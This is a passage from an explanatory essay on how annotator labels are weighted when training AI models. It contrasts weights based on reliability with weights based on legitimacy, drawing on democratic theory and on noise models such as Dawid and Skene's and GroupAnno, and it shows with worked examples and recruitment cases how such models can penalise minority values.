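Noor's weight of 2.5 also depends on the makeup of the annotator pool and the population, not on Noor herself. It would fall to 1 if the company recruited enough believers, and rise to 6.25 if the relevant population were a country in which a quarter of the people share her faith. Designers therefore have to decide whom the annotators represent before they can calculate the weights. Weighting also adds no information about the believers. The company's knowledge of them still comes from 20 people, who may differ from believers who don't take online work.

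Coyne distinguishes a representative pool from a diverse one, which contains many kinds of people whatever their share of the population. Diversity helps when designers want to find all the ways an answer might hurt someone, since one annotator may be enough to point out a harm. Proportions matter when annotators decide the question by vote.

### Why knowing better does not make someone the boss

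None of these grounds gives extra votes to people with better judgment. Estlund's book contains the best-known defence of leaving judgment out. He defines authority as the moral power to require other people to act, and he considers the case for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. The case has three premises:

- There are true standards by which to judge political decisions.
- A few people know these standards better than others do.
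- Their better knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts that political questions have true answers and that some people know them better than others, though many democrats deny one or the other. He uses "true" in a modest sense, so that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. If some decisions are better than others, he finds it hard to believe that everyone is equally good at recognising them. But he rejects a third premise, that those who know better should therefore decide. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy", because a person can be right about what to do without that settling who should decide.

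Reliability is different from legitimacy. A doctor, for example, knows much more than her patient about whether an operation is wise, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

This shows that the argument for epistocracy has a gap, which some other premise might fill. Estlund tries to rule that out with the principle that nobody has authority over another person without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Some points of view don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others. But a point of view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund argues that even if the pope knew God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

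Claims that particular people are wiser than others fail this test, because someone can always reasonably doubt them. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund applies this point to proposals to give economists or college graduates more power. He argues only that some citizens could reasonably doubt the benefits of their education, not that there is strong reason to doubt them. Similarly, if a company gave annotators with a degree in ethics extra votes on religious jokes, Noor could reasonably doubt that the degree had taught them how much respect worship deserves.

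Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". Other critics argue that reasonable people can also reject majority rule, so Estlund's test would leave nobody with any authority.

Estlund answers that majority rule needs less justification than unequal votes. People in the minority have to accept one decision and may be in the majority next time, while unequal votes put some people formally and permanently under the power of others. This answer is weaker for a group that always loses, because, as Coyne notes, part of majority rule's appeal comes from people's chances of winning on other issues. If Noor and her fellow believers lose the vote on every joke about their religion, having an equal vote does little to help them. Weighting votes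 by stakes would address this problem without any claim that believers are wiser.

The philosopher Jason Brennan has a more promising reply, which Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to power. A nutritionist, for example, may not force a diet on someone, even if it would be good for him. But voters have power over other people too, and Brennan argues that those people shouldn't have to submit to decisions by someone ignorant or morally unreasonable. He would therefore take power away from incompetent voters without claiming that experts have a right to rule.

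This fits Ben well. His careless clicks affect everyone who will use the assistant, and nobody could reasonably insist that he has a right to impose them. It fits sincere dissenters less well. Only relative weights matter in a weighted vote, so halving Noor's vote has the same effect as doubling everyone else's. A company that cuts her weight for incompetence is still claiming that the others are better judges, and it needs a justification she could reasonably be expected to accept. Evidence that she didn't read the joke would justify the cut, but the fact that she disagrees with most people about it would not.

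Ana's label can still count for more on drug doses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject extra votes for experts, because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. But they make an exception where all the voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know. Everyone who asks about a painkiller wants the correct dose, so giving Ana's label more weight doesn't leave anyone's interests underrepresented. Where interests differ, Brighouse and Fleurbaey want experts to influence decisions by persuading the other voters. Annotators usually can't do this, because they work alone and never hear one another's reasons.

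### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne turns these distinctions into advice for designers, based on his three roles for annotators. Annotators in the extension role apply the designers' own judgment. Those in the evidence role help the designers find something out. Those in the authority role make decisions that give the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
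|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' labels or with one another | One winning answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether annotators agree | One winning answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Keep the share of support for each answer |
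| Authority | A random or representative sample | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The advice on checking labels applies most directly to accuracy scores. When annotators show what a divided community thinks, or decide a question on its behalf, low agreement among them is not evidence of poor work.

Coyne thinks annotators cannot have the roles of extension and authority at once, because designers who select annotators for agreeing with them, and overrule them when they don't, remove the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because matching the designers' opinion and finding the truth are different goals. They are compatible when the designers' policy is simply to get the facts right, and the company should then recruit people who know the facts. Evidence and authority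 combine most easily. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the court selected the jurors.

Coyne expects three kinds of failure when designers mix roles carelessly. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. His example is a research project at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The project let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which made the annotators' judgments less independent. Coyne acknowledges that these discussions may have been necessary in practice.

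Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI asked InstructGPT annotators to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. One annotator might apply company policy, another might use her own standards, and a third might guess at the public's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often agree so little.

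Misattribution is a mismatch between what a company tells the public and what it does. For example, a company might remove the panellists who disagreed with its staff, then announce that a representative panel decided how its assistant talks about religion. If the assistant later causes harm, the panel appears to share the responsibility, although the company kept most of the control.

Coyne thinks developers have their own claim to decide how an assistant behaves, because they own the system and its answers affect their reputation. He sees no moral need for them to consult anyone else on whether it should sound excited or neutral. Their claim is weaker when a decision has a large effect on the public, such as whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks the choice between answering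 and declining needs democratic input.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give companies less discretion. They apply their principle to decisions inside private organisations as well as governments, and doubt that being free to leave makes up for having no say. Users who dislike an assistant's manner can often switch to another. But Noor can't escape the effects of a popular assistant's jokes about her religion by switching, because other people will still read and repeat them. Her claim doesn't depend on her being a customer. On this view it doesn't depend on the company's consent either, unlike Coyne's authority role.

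### People targeted by a slur

The people who know the most about a harm can also have the most at stake. If a comment contains a slur, for example, members of the targeted group may both understand it best and have the most to lose from it. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue for paying special attention to these members' ratings because they would be the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience of the harm.

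Fleisig and colleagues trained a system to predict how members of the group a comment targets would rate it. Their main dataset contained more than 100,000 comments, each rated by five annotators on a scale from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The annotators also answered questions about their background and experiences online. One small language model predicted each annotator's rating from the comment and these answers, and another predicted which group the comment targeted. Together, the models estimated the targeted group's ratings.

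The table compares the system with one that saw only the text of the comments. The figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| What the system predicted | Text only | Text, background and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| A rating by a member of the targeted group | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The average rating by members of the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| How much members of the targeted group differed (variance) | 1.69 | 1.22 |

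Information about the annotators clearly helped, but identifying the targeted groups was harder. The researchers checked 100 comments by hand and found that the system had named exactly the right groups in 58% and at least partly the right ones in 81%. Both language models were small and are now long out of date, so the experiment matters mainly for its design.

The errors measure how well the system predicted people's ratings, not whether the targeted group was right about the harm or was entitled to decide, so the experiment can't provide evidence for one reason over the other. The two reasons have different practical consequences if only one of them holds.

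If members of the group know more but have no special stake, their extra weight is a reliability weight, and an outsider who understands the slur equally well should get the same weight. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related social media posts in which experts familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than other annotators. They also cite a study in which annotators were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive if they knew what dialect it was. Giving annotators this kind of context can therefore partly replace giving extra weight to those who already know it.

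Suppose that members of the group have more at stake but know no more than anyone else. A member who has never heard the slur keeps her extra weight, and an outside expert on slurs gets none. Explaining the word's history to the other annotators may change their votes, but it doesn't reduce her claim to extra weight. If members disagree, designers have no reason to defer to the best-informed member. They should count all the members' votes, and the variance that the system tried to predict becomes part of the result.

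The two cases also differ on whether predictions could replace the people. A perfect predictor would serve just as well if designers wanted the members' ratings only for their knowledge. But if the aim is to give members a say, a predicted vote is a poor substitute, because the person hasn't considered the question and can't change her mind. Fleisig and colleagues warn against using their system instead of recruiting more people from minority groups, and suggest using it to find comments to consult them about.

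Both reasons probably hold for many slurs, but designers can still ask two separate questions. Annotators need knowledge to answer "What harm would this comment do?", and their answer can inform everyone who votes on "Should the assistant be allowed to write it?" A single multiplier for group membership would hide which question the weighting was meant for.

### Are some people better at moral judgment?

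One objection to this argument is that reliability weights make sense for values too. People have sincerely defended slavery, and most of us think they were objectively wrong. If moral judgments can be mistaken, some annotators probably make fewer mistakes than others. On this view, counting everyone equally reduces accuracy without any benefit.

John Stuart Mill proposed something similar for elections in the nineteenth century. Every voter would have at least one vote, and educated people would have more, much as reliable annotators go from one vote to two in the scheme for sorting retail products. Estlund thinks Mill's proposal is stronger than its reputation because it keeps the benefit of many perspectives and gives weight to education, which is easier to identify than wisdom. The point about perspectives goes back to Aristotle, who argued that a wise few may judge better after less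 wise people join them.

Estlund accepts that some people have better moral judgment than others, but he denies that this gives them authority over people who reasonably doubt that their judgment is better. Another reply is to deny that there are moral truths, but his argument doesn't require this.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that moral competence is too controversial to measure and that an official low score would be humiliating. They allow the exclusion of people below a publicly defensible threshold, such as a minimum age, and treat everyone above it as equally competent. People below the threshold keep their stakes, and trustees use the remaining share of power on their behalf. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take proper account of the person's interests, who may not be the person with the most general knowledge.

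The practical difficulty is even more serious for annotation, because without an answer key designers have to estimate moral accuracy from agreement, and a majority can share a prejudice. Estlund points out that people with systematically racist or sexist views could easily do worse than a coin flip on questions about race or sex. If most annotators held such views, scoring by agreement would rank them highest and rank the people who saw through the prejudice lowest. Designers could use their own moral judgments as the key instead, but the scores would then measure agreement with the designers, which is Coyne's extension role.

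The objection still has some force. Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't help someone torture a child, and designers needn't leave that open to a vote. They can limit which verdicts a vote may reach without ranking the voters. Coyne similarly requires that annotators' decisions about what counts as harmful reflect at least a reasonable view of harm. Where reasonable people disagree, as they do about the joke, a better moral judge may well exist, but designers can't identify her in a way that the others would have to accept.

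### The two weights compared

An annotator who is usually wrong on two-answer questions gets a negative log-odds weight. A negative legitimacy weight would make no sense, because Noor's interest in what an assistant says about her religion can't be a reason to do the opposite of what she wants.

| Question | Reliability weight | Legitimacy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be negative? | Yes, if the person is wrong more often than chance | No. The lowest value is zero, for someone with no claim to a say |
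| Does it depend on agreement with others? | It shouldn't if an answer key exists. Without one, it usually does, because agreement stands in for accuracy | No. A person has the same claim when she dissents |
| Does it change as data arrive? | Yes, as her labels reveal more about her accuracy | Her labels don't change it. New facts about stakes, the population or the make-up of the sample can |
| Can it pass to a better-informed substitute? | Yes. Anyone who supplies equally accurate and independent labels can take her place | Not because the substitute knows more. A trustee may act for someone who can't represent herself |

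## How a noise model scores different values as low accuracy

When two groups of different sizes hold different values, a noise model such as Dawid and Skene's tends to estimate answers that match the larger group's. Members of the smaller group therefore get low accuracy scores even if they label carefully and honestly.

### Ten annotators in two groups

Suppose ten annotators label an assistant's jokes as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Ana and seven others belong to group A, and Noor and one other person belong to group B. Each group has a verdict on every joke. Noor is as careful as Ana, because every annotator reports her own group's verdict 95% of the time and makes a mistake the other 5%. The groups agree on 70% of the jokes. The other 30% are divisive items, on which the groups sincerely hold opposite verdicts.

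The model assumes that each joke has one correct answer and that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. The algorithm starts from the majority vote, and eight people nearly always outvote two, so from the first round its estimated answers to the divisive jokes are A's verdicts. For simplicity, this example assumes that they match A's verdict on every joke.

Ana's estimated accuracy is then 0.95. Noor matches the estimated answer 95% of the time on the jokes the groups agree about, but only 5% of the time on the divisive ones, when she slips. Her estimated accuracy is

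0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

The log-odds formula gives Ana a weight of 2.94 and Noor a weight of 0.75. The eight members of A have a combined weight of 23.56 and the two members of B have 1.51, so B has about 6% of the weight even though it makes up 20% of the people.

| Share of divisive items | B's estimated accuracy | Weight of each B | B's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 20% |
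| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 13% |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.36 | negative |

The figure of 0.68 is misleading because it averages Noor's 95% accuracy on one kind of joke with her 5% accuracy on the other. The low weight applies to all her labels, including those on jokes that both groups judge alike. If the dataset also contains questions about drug doses, and the designers fit one score per person, her dissent about religion will also reduce her influence on the answers about doses.

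A full confusion matrix can make this worse for the labels that matter most to B. Suppose A accepts half of all the jokes, and every divisive joke is one that A accepts and B rejects. Divisive jokes then make up 60% of those A accepts. Noor's overall score is still 0.68, but she says "acceptable" for only 41% of the jokes the model classes as acceptable, and "not acceptable" for 95% of those it classes as not acceptable. Her vote has a weight of 2.10 when she approves of a joke but only 0.48 when she objects, because she objects to most jokes in both classes.

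### What weighting adds to majority vote

B does badly under a plain majority vote too. If all ten annotators label every joke, B loses almost every divisive one by eight to two. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) criticises majority vote for limiting how far minority perspectives appear in the data.

Weights change the result when each item goes to only a few annotators. Suppose a company has 150 annotators in the same proportions, 120 from A and 30 from B, and sends each joke to five of them at random, as in *NUTMEG*'s simulations. One divisive joke goes to three annotators from B, who all object, and two from A, who both accept it. Under majority rule, the joke is not acceptable.

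With the weights from the example, the two As multiply the odds that the joke is acceptable by 19 × 19, or 361. Each B divides them by 0.68/0.32, or 2.125, so the three Bs together divide them by about 9.6. The result is odds of about 38 to 1, or about 97% confidence that the joke is acceptable, even though the annotators voted 3–2 against it.

If every annotator votes with her group, B gets a majority of the five votes on about 5.5% of the divisive jokes. With the weights, it takes four Bs to outvote one A, and even then the model's confidence in their verdict is only 52%. Four or more Bs see the same joke only about 0.6% of the time, so weighting takes away most of the few divisive jokes that B would have won.

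The noise model is also overconfident on items where B would have been outvoted anyway. When all ten annotators vote with their groups, a soft label based on vote shares is 80% "acceptable" and 20% against. The model's odds that the joke is acceptable are nearly four billion to one, so using its probability as the soft label would almost completely hide the two annotators' objections.

Noise models are often overconfident even on questions with reference answers. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 39 datasets of human labels, measuring the gap between each method's confidence and how often it was right. The average gap was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid and Skene's method, which was too confident, and 12.0 for majority vote, whose vote shares were too cautious. They also prove that an ideal Bayesian vote has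 no such gap if its assumptions about the annotators are true. The overconfidence therefore suggests wrong assumptions, poor accuracy estimates, or both.

A standard correction called temperature scaling makes the probabilities less extreme until they fit a set of items with known answers. In the same experiments, it reduced the average gap for Dawid and Skene's method to 5.9 points. But designers have no known answers for the jokes. The correction also never changes which answer is most probable, so it could lower the 97%, but the result would still go against the three people who objected.

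Finally, a noise model gives the company an accuracy score for every annotator. The share of items on which Noor agrees with the majority would be about the same number, but people would probably hesitate more to dismiss someone for a low "agreement rate" than for low "accuracy". If the company drops everyone who scores below 0.7, it will drop every member of B and keep every member of A.

The company's quality statistics would then improve. In the pool of ten, two randomly chosen annotators give the same label about 82% of the time. After both Bs leave, the figure rises to 90.5%, although nobody has become more careful. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high scores on standard agreement measures require designers to remove divergent annotators or labels. This claim is too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement. However, removing dissenters is quicker than rewriting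 instructions.

### Honest votes that count backwards

If 60% of the jokes are divisive, Noor's estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. Her weight is then −0.36, so the model counts each of her votes as evidence for the opposite label.

If two As accept a joke and three Bs reject it, the As' votes alone give the model 99.7% confidence that the joke is acceptable. Adding the three rejections raises that to 99.9%. Noor could help her side only by voting for jokes she finds unacceptable. The model also counts her votes as evidence for the opposite answer on the other 40% of jokes, where she and Ana agree.

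A negative weight makes sense for an annotator who has mixed up the two buttons, since reversing her labels recovers what she meant. But reversing Noor's labels gives A's opinion, which Noor doesn't hold.

B's weight turns negative only when more than half the items are divisive, whether people make mistakes 5% or 20% of the time. Groups that disagree on that many items must be rare in a general dataset, but they are more likely in one that a company builds from contested questions to learn about them.

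Some annotators of real preference pairs do score below one half. Huang and colleagues estimated reliability scores for the annotators of two preference datasets. In MultiPref the average was 0.646, with a long tail of people below 0.4. In HelpSteer2, which had a small group of annotators, the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest MultiPref scores mainly to people who labelled very few pairs, which is plausible. They describe the HelpSteer2 range as variation in annotation quality, which may also be right, but we can't tell from the scores whether a low-scoring annotator was careless or had a different idea of a good answer.

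### Disagreements that come in groups

The log-odds weights are correct only if annotators' errors are independent, and the errors of B's two members are not. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, describes independence as the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model.

According to the model, each of them is wrong 32% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same joke about 10% of the time. In the example, both are "wrong" on 27% of the jokes, nearly all of them divisive. Their labels differ from A's on the same jokes because they hold the same values, not because they copied each other or made the same mistake.

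This failure can also occur outside the example. *Dealing with Disagreements* notes that annotators' decisions are often correlated because they reflect subjective biases. Medical statisticians use models of the same form to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when nobody knows who has the disease. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) notes that without independence, the best way to combine labels depends on how the errors are related. In the worst case, where every labeller is a copy of the others, no method can do better than the most accurate labeller.

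As long as A's verdict counts as the truth, a model that allows for the correlation between B's members gives B even less influence. Members of B share their verdict, so three of them provide little more evidence about A's verdict than one does. Their three objections should divide the odds by about 2.3, whereas the independent model divides them by 9.6. On the joke with the 3–2 vote, allowing for the correlation raises the confidence that the joke is acceptable from 97% to more than 99%.

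This high figure is correct as a measure of what group A thinks of the joke. It misleads only people who take it to show whether the joke is acceptable. Given the same five votes, a model that included each annotator's group and a separate verdict for each group would put the probability that the groups disagree at about 99%.

Designers who don't know the groups may struggle to find them with the usual statistical checks. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to make the same errors. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 settings and fitted a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. A common check, which compares the correlations in the data with those the model predicts, identified the correlated pair only 12% of the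 time and wrongly flagged the other two tests as correlated 65% of the time. The model also typically overestimated the share of sick patients the correlated tests detected by about 9 percentage points.

The simulation shows how a company could mistake the people outside a bloc for the bloc, although annotation projects usually have many more than four annotators, which should make groups easier to find.

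### Different values or a shared mistake

Even designers who know exactly who belongs to each group still face an identification problem, which arises when several explanations predict the same data equally well. At least three explanations fit the ten annotators' labels:

- The jokes have no single correct verdict, and the groups hold different values.
- Every joke has a correct verdict, which A knows, and B makes a shared mistake about 30% of the jokes.
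- Every joke has a correct verdict, which B knows, and A makes a shared mistake about 30% of the jokes.

In each case, the groups have the same verdict on 70% of the items and opposite verdicts on 30%, and everyone slips 5% of the time. The probability of any set of labels depends only on these numbers, so it is the same under all three explanations. Labels on a million more jokes would make the estimate of the 30% more precise but would not favour any explanation over the others.

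Suppose the items are drug doses instead, and the members of B all learned from an out-of-date leaflet that is wrong about 30% of the drugs. The table of labels could be identical to the one for the jokes, but a low weight for B would be justified here because its members are wrong about those doses.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm still gives one answer because it assumes that annotators make errors independently. Under that assumption, if B's verdict on a divisive joke were true, all eight members of A would have to make the same mistake by coincidence. With an accuracy of 0.95 for the group whose verdict is true and 0.68 for the other, the ten labels are about 680 times as probable if A's verdict is true as if B's is. But eight people who share a prejudice or an upbringing can make the same mistake for that reason. Without the independence assumption, A's only advantage is that it has more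 members.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about inferring what a person wants from what she does. They explain her behaviour with a reward function, which describes how much she values each outcome, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who pursues her goals well acts exactly like someone with the opposite goals who always does what serves them worst.

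Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. A negative weight is an example of a reversed explanation. It implies that Noor shares A's values and reports them backwards, when she could just as well have different values and report them accurately.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about the actions of a single agent, so it applies to a pool of annotators only by analogy. Their conclusion that observations have to be combined with what they call normative assumptions, which observations alone can't supply, seems right here too. People make such assumptions all the time, such as that someone who has read and understood a joke means what she says about it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share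 many of these assumptions.

For factual questions, outside evidence can make estimates of annotators' accuracy much more reliable. According to the US medical research agency NIH, a 2004 paper by its statisticians Albert and Dodd showed that estimates of a test's accuracy depend on how the model assumes the errors are related, and that competing models are nearly impossible to tell apart. Their follow-up paper found that having a correct diagnosis for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to that assumption. Designers can likewise look up some drug doses, but nobody can look up whether an assistant should tell a joke about Noor's religion.

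More labels can help distinguish consistent disagreement from noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators labelled for hateful and offensive language. With only three annotators per post, it could not separate real differences in people's thresholds from noise. Many labels from Noor and her fellow believers would show that they consistently disagree with A, which rules out random clicking. But we would expect the same consistent disagreement whether they had different values or shared a mistake.

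### GroupAnno and group bias

Researchers noticed that annotators in the same group seemed to make similar errors. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, built a noise model called GroupAnno to correct for this. It accounts for group membership but still assumes each item has one true label, so it treats differences between groups as biases to remove.

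Liu and colleagues studied comments from English Wikipedia. In one set, 2,190 annotators labelled 115,864 comments for personal attacks and for aggression. In another, 3,591 annotators labelled 159,686 comments for toxicity. Each comment had about ten labels per task. They compared pairs of annotator groups by how often each group flagged the comments that both had labelled.

| Annotators | Flagged as a personal attack | Flagged as aggressive | Flagged as toxic |
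|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of English | 20.0% | 23.2% | 16.9% |
| Non-native speakers | 14.4% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Women | 18.7% | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Men | 16.0% | 17.7% | 12.1% |
| Over 30 | 18.5% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Under 30 | 15.8% | 17.8% | 12.5% |

They then estimated each person's bias from the share of truly offensive comments she flagged and the share of harmless ones she didn't. They had no true labels, so they used the majority vote instead. Age and native language made a statistically significant difference to both rates for attacks and aggression, while education made no significant difference on any task. But these tests measure each person's distance from the majority, which can't show whether she or the majority was mistaken.

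GroupAnno models an annotator's bias as the sum of an overall average, an effect for each of her groups, and a personal effect. It estimates these effects together with the true labels, starting from the majority vote. The group effects are useful when a new annotator has too few labels of her own to judge her by. In the jokes example, a new believer could start with a score close to Noor's 0.68 before labelling anything.

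The 2021 paper reported large improvements on the Wikipedia comments, measured by F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of offensive comments a system finds with the share of its flagged comments that are offensive. For aggression, a classifier trained with GroupAnno scored 0.862, compared with 0.513 for one trained on majority votes. In the peer-reviewed version under the same title, by Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), those scores are 0.961 and 0.953, and the improvement over majority vote across the three tasks is only about 0.01.

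Even this small improvement doesn't show that GroupAnno handles sincere disagreement well. For the 2022 test, the researchers kept only comments on which more than 80% of the labels agreed, and treated the majority label as correct. They reasoned that these comments are less controversial, so the majority is probably right. This is sensible for checking accuracy, but it removes most of the items on which a group's values would matter. In the ten-person example, a divisive joke gets exactly 80% agreement when everyone votes with her group, so the test would exclude it.

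Liu and colleagues' other real dataset suits their method better. Five annotators sorted 2,483 passages from meeting transcripts by whether the speaker was giving information, asking for it or doing neither. They then discussed 762 randomly chosen passages until they agreed on the labels, and the researchers treated those labels as the true ones. Discussion can favour whoever argues most confidently, but it also lets people notice that they misheard a phrase or misread the instructions.

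On 430 of these passages, GroupAnno was right 82.5% of the time and majority vote 78.6%, a difference of about 17 passages. A similar model without group effects was right 81.4% of the time, so the group effects account for only about five of those 17 passages. The best of the other methods was less than one passage behind GroupAnno.

GroupAnno's rationale is right for tasks like this one, where the categories have definitions. A non-native speaker may mistake a polite request for a statement because she does not know an idiom. Someone who shares her first language may well make the same mistake, so it is useful to learn about it from both of them. The rationale is also right when annotators apply a company's written policy and one group has consistently misunderstood a rule.

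The rationale for correcting the Wikipedia labels is weaker. Liu and colleagues cite social science research suggesting that people from different groups apply different standards because their experiences differ, but they treat the resulting differences as bias that makes annotations defective. Non-native speakers may have flagged fewer comments because they missed some English insults, which would be label noise. Or they may have understood the comments and been less bothered by rudeness, which would be a value disagreement. GroupAnno would apply the same correction in both cases.

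## Where training pipelines use one weight for both jobs

GroupAnno treats a group's different labels as a bias to correct. Pipelines that train assistants can do much the same at several stages, beginning with recruitment.

### Recruitment at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each described in 2022 how they chose annotators, and they took opposite approaches to agreement.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers, so it gave candidates a screening test. Coyne reports that the test compared candidates' judgments with the researchers' and had a "soft" cutoff at 75% agreement.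 The researchers also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups.

The test can penalise the sensitivity OpenAI was looking for. If a candidate flags a joke about Noor's religion because she recognises an insult that the researchers missed, her agreement score falls. The score is a sound measure of reliability only if the right answer is whatever the researchers think. OpenAI acknowledged this in a statement Coyne quotes, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne classes the project as extension, with annotators standing in for the designers. But annotators selected for agreeing with the researchers can't also speak for the groups whose preferences OpenAI hoped to respect.

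The screening doesn't seem to have made the group more consistent either. OpenAI hired more annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, to see whether its model suited people who hadn't supplied the training data. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. OpenAI didn't design this to test screening, so the gap may have other causes.

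*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that Anthropic did not filter annotators on agreement. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge answers well, so they spot-checked the writing. The annotators mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the annotators' choices, the two matched only about 63% of the time. The average annotator would have fallen below a 75% cutoff, although the two companies measured agreement on different tasks.

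Anthropic's annotators still had very uneven weights. When the researchers first reviewed the data, about 20 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had supplied roughly 80% of it. Every comparison counted equally in training, so these workers had far more influence than the other annotators, whether or not they were more accurate or had a better claim to a say. Anthropic also left out every comparison in which the annotator chose the weakest preference on the scale, which removed more labels from people who often found two answers nearly equal.

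The recruits on Mechanical Turk were all based in the United States. Anthropic's researchers tried an international pool and found its work considerably worse, but they relied on spot-checks and did no systematic study. The cause may have been poor English, low effort, or unfamiliar ideas about what a good answer looks like, and the designers can't easily tell these apart by spot-checking. Whatever the reason, recruiting only in the United States gave people elsewhere almost no say in what "harmful" meant.

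Both accounts are more than four years old, so they are evidence about two influential early projects, not about how either company recruits now.

### Gold questions and agreement thresholds

Companies keep checking annotators after hiring them. Gold questions, like Crowd-BT's gold pairs, have known answers, and designers mix them in with other items so that annotators can't pick them out. An attention check tests only whether an annotator read the item, for example by including an instruction to press a certain button. With an agreement threshold, companies remove annotators, or send back batches of their work, when too few of their labels match other annotators' labels.

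The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard criteria for screening annotators: how much they agree with one another and how much they agree with experts. Designers keep only the annotators who agree closely with experts. The survey presents both criteria as ways to get high-quality feedback, and for many tasks they are.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) offers some evidence for this. The researchers hired people to judge questions with known answers after reading arguments from language models. After a week of training, they removed workers who wrote poor explanations or were in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus. They later checked the workers' accuracy against the answer key and found that accuracy and agreement ranked them very similarly, so agreement was a good substitute for accuracy in this study.

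It is a poorer substitute when the annotators disagree about politics. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a safety dataset that 70 full-time annotators worked on. The researchers and annotators had trouble agreeing on what counts as a harmless response to a harmful prompt. They differed on whether a wrong answer could be harmless and on how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers accepted a batch of labels only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

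The researchers blamed the disputes on overly simple criteria, and better criteria may account for much of the rise in agreement. But annotators could also have learned which view of gun control got their batches accepted. An outside company dealt with the annotators for the researchers, and it could have reached the same 90% agreement by explaining the rules, by training people to give the expected answer or by replacing those who wouldn't.

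The number of dissenters a threshold removes depends heavily on which items the designers use to measure agreement. If Noor matches the researchers as often as she matches group A, her overall agreement falls below 75% once more than 22% of the test items are divisive. With a 90% threshold, fewer than 6% would be enough to exclude her. If the gold questions are all about drug doses or arithmetic, she passes no matter how much she disagrees about religion.

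An overall agreement rate can't show which groups a check removes. Designers would have to record how often members of each group fail, and on which items. If believers failed mainly on jokes about their religion while passing the attention checks, the company would have good reason to suspect it was removing a point of view.

Designers can also apply a threshold to pairs instead of people, by discarding pairs on which annotators disagree. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a case study on summarising text, found that reward models trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels led to better downstream results, contrary to the view that higher agreement is always better. The disputed pairs evidently contained something useful, which is a reason to hesitate before discarding them, though summarisation is a narrow test.

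### Correcting labels with a reward model

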